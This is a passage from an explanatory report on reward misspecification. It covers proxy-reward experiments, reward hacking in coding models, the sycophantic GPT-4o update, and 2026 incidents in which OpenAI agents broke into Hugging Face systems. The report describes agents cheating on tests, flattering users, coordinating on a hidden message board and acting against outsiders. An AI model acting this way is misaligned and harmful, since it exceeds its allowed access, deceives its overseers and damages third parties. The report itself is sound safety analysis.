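The COVID proxy that leaves out political cost counts only public health and the economy. Larger agents brought in restrictions earlier than smaller ones, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. But people faced strict rules when they could see few signs of infection, which the true reward counts as a political cost. Whether the larger agents did harm therefore depends on the researchers' formula, since many people might prefer a policy with less illness and fewer restrictions overall.

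The insulin agent's proxy measures the patient's health risk, while the true reward is the expected cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger agents reduced the risk but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues put insulin at $0.32 a unit and an emergency hospital visit at $1,350, so the extra insulin would pay for itself only if it prevented about one visit per 4,200 units. It prevented fewer than that, so the larger agents' treatment cost more.

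### The car on the ramp

An agent can improve average speed while making average commute time worse, even though the two seem to measure the same thing. Suppose nine cars are on a highway and a self-driving car is on the ramp, and each has 600 metres to go. If the tenth car merges, all ten average 20 metres per second and arrive in 30 seconds. If it stops on the ramp, the other nine don't have to slow down, so they average 25 metres per second and arrive in 24 seconds. The average speed of all ten cars rises to 22.5 metres per second, counting the stationary car as 0. But if that car is still waiting after five minutes, the average journey will take more than 51 seconds instead of 30.

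In the simulation, small agents merged and slowed the other cars slightly. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp and left them there.

Someone who had studied only the small agents would have seen cars merging and reasonable commute times. They would have expected the same trend in larger agents, because no agent they had studied had found the other strategy. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender, true utility rose and fell smoothly, and the sensitivities gave a warning well before the peak. Pan and colleagues found little warning of their phase transitions. One likely reason is that an agent gains nothing by moving part of the way towards stopping, since a car that hesitates and then merges probably slows the traffic more than one that merges briskly.

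### Other kinds of capability

Pan and colleagues mainly measured capability by model size, varying the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000. They also tried three other measures, each in one simulation.

One experiment varied the precision of the traffic agent's actions by rounding its chosen acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With smaller steps, the proxy reward stayed about the same but the true reward fell. Another experiment varied what the COVID agent could observe by changing how many people took tests. With more testing, the proxy reward was again similar and the true reward was slightly lower. An auditor who watched only the proxy would have seen little change in either case.

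Finally, they trained a Riverraid agent for longer, using the proxy that gives too little weight to smooth movement. The proxy and true rewards both rose at first, and then the true reward fell. In the table this proxy looks harmless, because making the model larger didn't lower the true reward. Testing one kind of capability can therefore miss harm that testing another would reveal.

The other Riverraid proxy rewarded agents for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and scored more points, which were the true reward. But some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level, earning a high proxy reward for doing nothing.

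True reward also fell with proxies that weren't obviously bad. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward, both for agents at the start of training and for fully trained ones. It was positive in most of the cases they tested, including some where the true reward later fell, and negative only for average speed in merging traffic. As with the cleaning robot's bleach in the opening section, early agreement doesn't guarantee that a proxy will keep tracking the true reward under stronger optimisation.

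### Comparing a new policy with a trusted one

In real traffic or a real epidemic, nobody may be able to measure the true reward often enough to catch a sudden fall. Pan and colleagues therefore proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. The auditor starts with a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not the best possible. A detector then scores how unusual each new policy is compared with the trusted one.

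To do this, the detector runs the new policy and stops at regular intervals. At each stop, it compares the probability that the new policy would take each action with the probability that the trusted policy would take it in the same situation. One measure of the difference is the Hellinger distance,

½ Σ (√p − √q)²,

where p and q are the two policies' probabilities for an action and the sum runs over all the actions. It is 0 if the policies agree exactly and 1 if they never choose the same action. Suppose the trusted COVID policy would tighten restrictions with a probability of 10%, keep them with 80% and relax them with 10%. If the new policy would tighten them with 80%, keep them with 10% and relax them with 10%, the distance is 0.33. The detector's final score is either the average distance over the run or the range, which is the gap between the largest and smallest distances. Another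 detector used the average of a similar measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence.

The test covered 74 policies of various sizes. One of the researchers labelled each policy as acceptable or problematic based on its true reward, and the team left out ambiguous ones. The percentages below are the chance that a detector gives a random problematic policy a higher score than a random acceptable one. Random guessing would get 50%.

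| Case | Problematic policies | Average Jensen-Shannon | Average Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merging traffic, speed measured in one place | 9 of 16 | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
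| COVID, political cost left out | 6 of 13 | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

These figures are rough because the samples are small. Seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones make only 21 pairs, so 81% means the detector ranked 17 of them correctly.

Every detector scored below 60% in at least one case. The two averages were little better than guessing when the proxy was average speed, where larger agents parked on the ramp. The range did best on COVID, perhaps because the larger agents differed from the trusted policy mainly at the few moments when they tightened restrictions early. But an auditor who didn't yet know which policies were harmful couldn't tell which detector to use.

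Even a perfect detector of this kind would show only that two policies behave differently. A policy may differ from the trusted one because it is much better, as a skilled Riverraid pilot would be compared with a clumsy one. The detector also can't identify which variable has changed, because it compares accelerations, not journey times. Its advantage is that nobody has to list the variables beforehand. Once it flagged a policy, a person could watch that policy and would soon notice a problem such as a car parked on the ramp.

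The comparison is also less informative in situations that the trusted policy would never have reached, since nobody has checked how that policy behaves there. If developers train an agent to avoid setting off the detector, the agent may learn to fool it. Pan and colleagues warn that detectors would have to withstand this.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) returns to the traffic example and compares the situations that policies reach as well as their actions. Human drivers hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp, so an agent that must stay close to human driving can't gain much by stopping there. The paper proves a lower bound on how much the agent's true reward improves over that of a base policy, such as human driving. The bound holds if the proxy and the true reward are correlated under the base policy and the agent never does anything the base policy would never do. *Robust Optimization for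 Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this work and counts an agent as exploiting its proxy only if its true reward is lower than the base policy's. That definition separates harmful differences from harmless ones, but an auditor needs the true reward to apply it.

### Thresholds in language models

Pan and colleagues' agents were tiny by present standards. The trusted policy in the average-speed case had a single layer of four hidden units. There is some evidence of similar thresholds in language models, which have billions of parameters.

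Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained models to solve programming problems, using incomplete tests as the proxy. A program could pass without solving the problem, for example by returning an object defined to equal whatever the test compares it with. By the end of training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters cheated in 8% of its solutions, one with 7 billion in 48% and one with 14 billion in 65%. Beigi and colleagues call this a threshold-like pattern, though three sizes are too few to distinguish a jump from a steep slope. During the largest model's training, its true score, measured on the complete tests, rose to 49% and then collapsed to 12%, while its proxy score climbed to 86%. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the true score fell in some models when cheating began but only levelled off in others.

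Comparisons between finished models don't show that more capable models cheat more. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents tests of each feature separately, then ran hidden tests that combined the features. Nearly all the agents passed the visible tests, and the stronger models did better on the hidden ones. But a weak model can fail a hidden test simply because its program has bugs, so the gap between visible and hidden scores measures more than cheating. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) found no significant overall trend in cheating over time, and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. The study couldn't rule out that cheating had shifted to harder tasks than the ones it used.

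How often a model cheats depends heavily on the task. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated 76.1% of the time. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), the newer Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 attempts at impossible coding tasks, while three other models cheated in 264 of 360. The two experiments differ too much to show that newer Claude models have improved, but the second does show that capable models can refrain from cheating even when they can't succeed honestly. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from such comparisons.

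A threshold may also depend on the difficulty of the task. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models from 2024 and 2025 on standard and harder versions of tasks with shortcuts. The shortcuts were the same in both versions, but an honest solution typically took 23 tool calls in the harder version and 12 in the standard one. All 13 models cheated more on the harder version. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 0% to 1.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 from 0% to 1.2%, although neither rise is statistically significant alone. When Thaman linked tasks into chains, cheating rose sharply once a chain had five steps, because the fifth step was the first whose result the agent couldn't check for itself. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) similarly found that more models tended to attempt cheating on tasks at the limit of what models can solve. An auditor who tests larger models but keeps the tasks easy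 could therefore miss the point at which they start to cheat.

### Predicting when it will start

Some of these changes can be predicted from measurements other than the harm itself. During training, Beigi and colleagues repeatedly asked their model whether given solutions were correct, whether the tests would accept them anyway, and how. The model's answers improved about 40 training steps before sustained cheating began. Versions that cheated less than 5% of the time but answered well were cheating 37% of the time 20 steps later. Retraining the model on the complete tests cut its cheating from 40% to 3% but hardly changed its answers. When the incomplete tests returned, sustained cheating reappeared after 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time.

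*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) predicts the training step at which a model will cheat on half of its answers. The researchers fitted a simulator to ten training runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict that step for a model with 4 billion parameters under eight training plans. The typical error was 11.3%, less than half the error from estimating the step with five real runs of the larger model. How often a model cheated before training was a poor predictor of when it would reach that step. The order of the training problems had a large effect, and orders chosen using the simulator delayed the step by 96.6% on average.

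*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) predicts which trick a model will exploit first when another language model judges its answers. One such trick is to answer a maths problem with a lone opening bracket, which some judges accept as correct. The prediction depends on how often the model produces each trick and how often the judge wrongly accepts it. If a training step uses 256 answers, a trick that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step, while one that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. The model should exploit the first trick sooner, even though the judge is more vulnerable to the second.

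This rule correctly identified the trick in all 12 of the main runs in which the model exploited one, while the judge's error rate alone identified it in only six. The researchers had planted the tricks in the starting model because that model rarely produced them unprompted. The rule doesn't predict later changes, and in several runs another trick overtook the first.

Deng and colleagues need a program that recognises each kind of cheating before they can fit their simulator. Lyu and colleagues work from a list of 14 tricks, so their method would give no warning of a trick that isn't on the list.

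## The flattering GPT-4o update and the search for unnamed traits in training data

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. The new version was sycophantic. It agreed with users and flattered them even when a correction would have served them better. OpenAI had tested the update in several ways, but no test measured sycophancy.

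### The update and its tests

After a model has learned to predict text, OpenAI trains it on examples of good answers. The model then writes its own answers, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like those that scored well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, as OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

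The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't report an experiment that removed the changes one by one.

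Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality, and the results generally looked good. Safety evaluations focused on harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model, and some said it "felt" slightly off. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style.

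OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, and some were researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that research had become part of the release process. The company weighed a vague remark from a few testers against good scores and satisfied users, and chose to launch.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early use and feedback had made it clear that ChatGPT was validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a test that Bloomberg reported, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. According to the article, ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew."

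Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

### What nobody measured

The thumbs ratings recorded whether users liked an answer but not whether they were right to like it. The omitted variable was therefore how often the model agreed with users without good reason. Such agreement raised the score directly, because a user who believes something false may well prefer an answer that confirms it.

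The A/B test was a weak check for flattery because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs ratings. If training had made the model better at earning a thumbs-up, that would have improved its test results, much as higher engagement makes a recommender look successful. An independent measurement would have needed examples of mistaken users and a record of how often the model corrected them.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also says the company put too much weight on short-term feedback and didn't fully consider how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A rating of one answer can't show whether acting on the answer turned out well, or whether the user has come to rely on a chatbot that always takes their side.

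### Counting how often a trait wins

An auditor who suspects a trait can look for it in the data before training. Much of this data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that someone preferred. The simplest test is to count how often the answer with more of the trait was preferred.

Answer length was an early example, and a computer can measure it without judgement. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, calculated how often always choosing the longer answer would predict the label correctly. If length made no difference, the result would be 50%. Their three datasets were only slightly tilted towards longer answers.

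Training turned this slight bias into a strong one. Singhal and colleagues trained reward models, which learn to predict the labels, and used them to train language models with 7 billion parameters. They sorted the answers into narrow bands by length and measured how much the reward had improved within each band. The lengths below are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Dataset | Average length before | Average length after | Share of reward gain not due to length |
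|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (answers to general questions) | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack (technical answers) | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD (conversations) | 59 | 94 | 27% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the model's gain in reward came from writing longer answers. Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only length. AI judges preferred the resulting answers to the original model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% after ordinary training. The judges may have favoured long answers, and longer answers can also be more informative.

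Balancing the data by length didn't reliably solve the problem. With balanced WebGPT pairs, the reward model no longer favoured long answers, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. With balanced RLCD data, the reward model still strongly favoured length. Counting how often answers with a trait win therefore shows whether the labels favour that trait, but doesn't predict how much training will exaggerate it.

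Sycophancy is harder to measure than length, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't a fault. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade both how far an answer agreed with the user's claim and whether the claim deserved agreement. They applied this grading to three widely used datasets. In HH-RLHF, paid workers chose the more helpful answer. In Chatbot Arena, members of the public voted on answers to their own prompts. In Community Alignment, people in five countries compared answers written to reflect diverse values.

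People preferred the more agreeable answer somewhat more often than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, and it was often largest where agreement was appropriate. But results varied widely around these averages. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, people favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, but the less agreeable one by 2.3 points in Community Alignment.

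Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple explanation that people generally teach models to flatter. However, they didn't train models on these labels, and the length experiments suggest that even a weak preference can have a large effect.

### How a slight preference grows

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Under ideal training, the new probability of an answer y is proportional to

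p(y) · exp(βr(y)),

where p(y) is its original probability, r(y) is its reward, and β is the optimisation pressure. A weaker penalty means a higher β.

Suppose a user states something false. The original model agrees with him 20% of the time and otherwise corrects him, and labellers prefer the agreeing answer in 55% of comparisons. Under the standard model of such choices, the reward for agreeing is higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.2β), so the trained model agrees 23% of the time if β is 1, 65% if it is 10, and 93% if it is 20. Singhal and colleagues' usual penalty corresponds to a β of 25, although real training only approximates this formula.

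An auditor who counted wins would find 55% in every case. The result also depends on how often the original model agreed with false claims. If it had done so only 0.1% of the time, a β of 10 would raise this to just 0.7%.

The direction of the change can also depend on β. Suppose the model has five equally likely ways of agreeing with the user and one way of correcting them. Labellers prefer each of four agreeing answers to the correction 65% of the time, but prefer the fifth only 5% of the time. The agreeing answers earn slightly less reward on average, so very weak training makes agreement rarer. But if β is 1, agreement rises from 20% to 27%, because training drops the fifth answer and favours the other four. A test after light training could therefore miss the problem, as tests of small agents did in the last section.

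Shapira and colleagues also looked for the reward gap in practice, using quiz questions on which a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts, the answers endorsing the mistake had the higher average reward.

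They then let a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. This test shows whether stronger optimisation is likely to exaggerate a trait. Developers can run it as soon as they have a reward model, but they have to name the trait first.

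The reason labellers would favour agreement is less certain. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the preference is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may believe the mistake in the prompt. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from the users who wrote the prompts. Independent labellers might reduce the problem, but the researchers haven't tested this.

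They also derive the smallest correction that would stop training from increasing agreement with false beliefs, which is a penalty on the agreeing answers. In the first example above, the penalty is 0.2, just enough to cancel the difference in reward. To apply the penalty, developers need a program that reliably detects unwarranted agreement during training. As with the detectors in the last section, a model trained against this program may learn to exploit its mistakes.

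### Letting the data suggest the traits

All of these tests require someone to suspect a particular trait first. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a three-step method for identifying candidate traits without that prior suspicion.

The first step is to look for ways the two answers in a pair tend to differ. An embedding model converts each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represent its meaning, and the method subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to reconstruct these differences from 32 features. It uses only about four features for each pair, which makes each feature more likely to represent something specific.

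The second step describes each feature in words. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes what distinguishes the answers, for example "uses emojis". Another model applies that description to 300 other pairs. If its judgements don't match the feature's values well enough, the method discards the feature.

Only the third step uses the labels. A regression estimates how much each trait changes an answer's chance of winning when length stays the same. Some of the results follow.

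| Dataset | Trait | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31% |
| Chatbot Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19% |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34% |
| Community Alignment | Is optimistic and leaves out criticism | +12% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10% |

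An auditor still has to interpret these results. Responses that mentioned sustainability did badly in Community Alignment mostly because it wasn't relevant to the prompts, but a reward model might learn to penalise it even when it is relevant. In Chatbot Arena, many of the unpopular refusals were correct responses to toxic requests. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature and retrained a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, compared with 25% for guessing, and its other abilities didn't suffer.

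They also checked the traits against the explanations some Community Alignment labellers had given for their choices, which the method had never used. In a sample of 5,000 explanations, an AI judge found that 60.4% matched at least one of the four traits active in the pair of responses, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive traits. Three outside researchers then rated 47 traits that predicted preferences. By the median rating, all 47 were clear and 41 were helpful for understanding what people preferred.

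*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) has a similar aim, but it asks a language model to propose principles directly from the pairs. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, 28 of its top 50 principles significantly predicted the labels, compared with 43 of 50 for their own method. It also missed the preference for unsafe answers in Chatbot Arena. Each method found some things the other didn't, so an auditor might reasonably use both.

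Applied to the GPT-4o update, Movva and colleagues' method could probably have found a preference for praise or encouragement. But it would struggle to distinguish deserved agreement from sycophancy, because it compares answers without looking at the prompt, and the researchers say that embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. They also left out questions with objectively correct answers. Thumbs ratings would be hard to use because they judge one answer at a time and the method needs pairs.

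Even with suitable data, the method can't reveal anything about flattery if both answers in every pair flatter the user. Before anyone pays for labels, the first two steps can at least show what a dataset can measure. The third step shows what the labels reward, but it doesn't predict which of those preferences training will exaggerate.

### Comparing the model before and after

Developers can see what training has exaggerated by comparing the trained model with the one they started from. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method that measures how much each layer's weights changed during feedback training, then trains sparse autoencoders on the activity of the five layers that changed most. However, a large change in the weights needn't mean a harmful change in behaviour.

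*BehaviorBox* (2025) compares two models without examining their internals. For each word in a text, it combines a representation of the word's context with the probabilities the two models assigned to the word. It then uses a sparse autoencoder to find specific kinds of context in which the models perform differently. Developers could apply it to the old and new versions of a chatbot without naming a trait in advance. They would still have to choose the texts, and texts in which no user is mistaken would reveal little about sycophancy.

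If developers do have a trait in mind, they can also measure it repeatedly during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with a 3-billion-parameter model and an AI judge instead of human labellers. They had Claude Opus write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The judge's instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

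Two models were trained for each of 20 values, the first with a judge that emphasised the value and the second with a judge that favoured its opposite. After 10 steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than the second. The gap grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when the rates were 39.88% and 36.93%. The judges' instructions stayed the same throughout, so the growth came from training.

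The effect is modest, and the researchers chose values because they were likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gap went in both directions. Still, replacing human labellers with an AI judge won't necessarily prevent sycophancy, because developers can accidentally write it into the instructions.

### Sycophancy in the models of 2026

To compare finished models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues built SycoDrift, a set of 3,298 messages that invite inappropriate agreement. The messages come from invented users with different personalities and use tactics such as flattery, hostility and emotional pressure. Each message is labelled by whether the user's claim is false, contested or impossible to verify. The model replies once, and a grader decides whether it should have challenged the claim and whether it did. The grader agreed with human judgements on about 92% of nearly 400 test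 examples.

The researchers tested 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rate of inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, so training a chatbot doesn't have to make it sycophantic. On average, models agreed inappropriately in 34.2% of cases when the user seemed closed to disagreement, and in 14.0% when the user seemed open to it.

Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before his message also raised the rate in all 14 models, by 6.97 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Placing a long conversation about science and maths between the profile and the message reduced the effect. Developers who test a chatbot without its memory could therefore underestimate how often it will flatter the people who use it most. OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had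 no evidence that it did so generally.

SycoDrift's messages are designed to provoke flattery, so these percentages don't estimate how often the models flatter real users. Each test also ends after one reply, so SycoDrift doesn't measure the change over time that OpenAI said it had neglected.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also promised to let behavioural problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to its testers' impressions. These commitments date from May 2025 and don't show what OpenAI or other developers test for in 2026.

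Outsiders can look for evidence in system cards, the reports that companies publish about a model's safety testing. But OpenAI wrote them for big launches, and it didn't announce the April update in advance because it expected the update to be subtle. It has since promised to explain the known limitations of smaller updates too. Outsiders can also run a test like SycoDrift themselves, as Bhattacharjee's team at Meta did with other companies' models, but usually only after the public has started using a model.

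## AI agents that acted on outside systems in 2026

An AI agent that can run commands on a computer may affect people who have never used it, whereas a flattering chatbot mainly affects its own users. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking skills. The agents' test score included no credit for leaving Hugging Face's systems alone, so the condition of those systems was an omitted variable.

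The test, ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability and measures whether the agent can exploit it. The agent proves success by submitting a piece of hidden data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access, and switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The agents used either the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol or a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

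According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one and changed a private repository, but the change never reached a product. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. Its investigators later recovered about 17,600 of the actions the agents took from 9 to 13 July, according to a timeline quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

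### How long it took to find out

Hugging Face, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, was the first to notice the intrusion, after several alerts together revealed it. When it told the public on 16 July, it didn't know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's security alert on 19 July concerned unusual activity inside its own network, not the attack on Hugging Face. The next day, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its intruder had taken them, which helped connect the two investigations. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced its part in the attack.

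*Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel et al., 2026) uses the case to explain why such discoveries are slow. The victim can't tell which company's model caused the harm, and the company has records of what its model did but doesn't know which of its many sessions harmed someone. The paper proposes that an authorised body, such as a law-enforcement agency, place distinctive text where the agent will read it and then ask AI companies to search their records for that text. This might have shortened the week between the end of the attack and OpenAI's discovery, but only if Hugging Face had noticed the agents while they were still active.

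OpenAI also had earlier warnings. In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in an internal store of software packages, and some reached the internet without permission; an internal team saw examples of both. On 27 June, a network alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the store as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the run could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the store, and it stopped working. Responders then found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the store offline and added new restrictions. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

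The table compares these events with an incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Event | When it happened | What revealed it | When the organisation running the agents knew | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message boards in OpenAI's training runs | From May | Observation by an internal team | Late May | By 5 August |
| Agents control an internal OpenAI service | 26 June to 5 July | Network alert, then an outage | Partly on 27 June, more fully on 5 July | By 26 August |
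| Attack on Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Agents control more of OpenAI's infrastructure | 19 July | Security alert | 19 July | By 5 August |
| Actions against outsiders in AISI's test | 25 to 28 July | Security monitoring | 28 July | By 26 August |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that OpenAI had missed some signs and failed to act on others. The alert of 27 June was one it failed to act on. OpenAI had represented the variable, in the opening section's sense, and could see that it had moved, but the people on call didn't think the change mattered enough to stop the run. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or understand its significance. More sensitive monitoring alone would not have corrected the on-call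 staff's judgement.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that Anthropic's agents had also escaped test environments to cheat on tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had documented dozens more cases across the major AI companies. It wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst.

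### Why the agents went to Hugging Face

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI's technical report gives much the same explanation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, after examining about 1,300 transcripts (records of an agent's actions and written reasoning). Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

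Many ExploitGym tasks turned out to be impossible because nobody could exploit the program through the intended vulnerability. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had also inferred from the published paper about the test that the scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained the flag. They went to Hugging Face mainly to look for records of other runs that might show how the scorer worked. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

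Under either explanation, the agents attacked to try to raise the score, so the attack resembles the pursuit of a control incentive more than a side effect. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks." That is true of the tasks as the designers meant them, but the agents were still trying to pass those tasks.

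As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had never built the transcript check, so the scorer would have accepted the flags the agents had already calculated. Someone who read only OpenAI's scoring program would therefore have seen little reason for agents to investigate the scorer. An auditor also needs to consider what agents might wrongly infer about their score.

Some of the effects were incidental. The 4 July outage gained the agents nothing, but it led responders to the administrator control the agents had been using. Monitoring for incidental effects can therefore help an auditor find deliberate ones.

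In the transcripts, agents also acknowledged that the attack was outside their task, then joined it because it would help the group. A rule requiring agents to ask before changing anything unfamiliar would have helped only if they had obeyed it.

### The test at AISI

A test at AISI in the same month allows a rough estimate of how often agents act on outside systems under one set of conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in which agents using seven models tried to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI gave the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against misuse.

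In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to support its request. A human maintainer rejected the code. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that harm was sometimes narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

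AISI had planned the test to compare two simulated networks and had no monitoring designed to catch actions against outsiders as they happened. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. They then reached the count of 19 by searching the transcripts of all 122 runs with automatic tools and having experts review them.

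According to AISI, the agents took these actions to solve the challenge. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that there was no permitted solution. But agents also did this in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the challenge as intended.

### What a clean test can show

Ten runs in 122 is a rate of 8.2%. If every run has the same probability p of including an unsanctioned action, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is

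(1 − p)ⁿ.

| True rate | 20 runs all clean | 122 runs all clean | 3,000 runs all clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2% | 18% | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
| 1% | 82% | 29% | Below 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 89% | 5% |

At AISI's rate, a team that stopped after 20 runs would have had an 18% chance of seeing no incidents. If the true rate were 1 in 1,000, a team would have an 89% chance of seeing no incidents in 122 runs, and would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

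Even if all 122 runs had been clean, the upper limit on the true incident rate would be about 2.5% by the usual 95% standard, because a rate of 2.5% would produce 122 clean runs slightly less than 5% of the time. (Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives a quick estimate of this limit.) A company that then launched 20,000 agents under the same conditions could not rule out 500 incidents.

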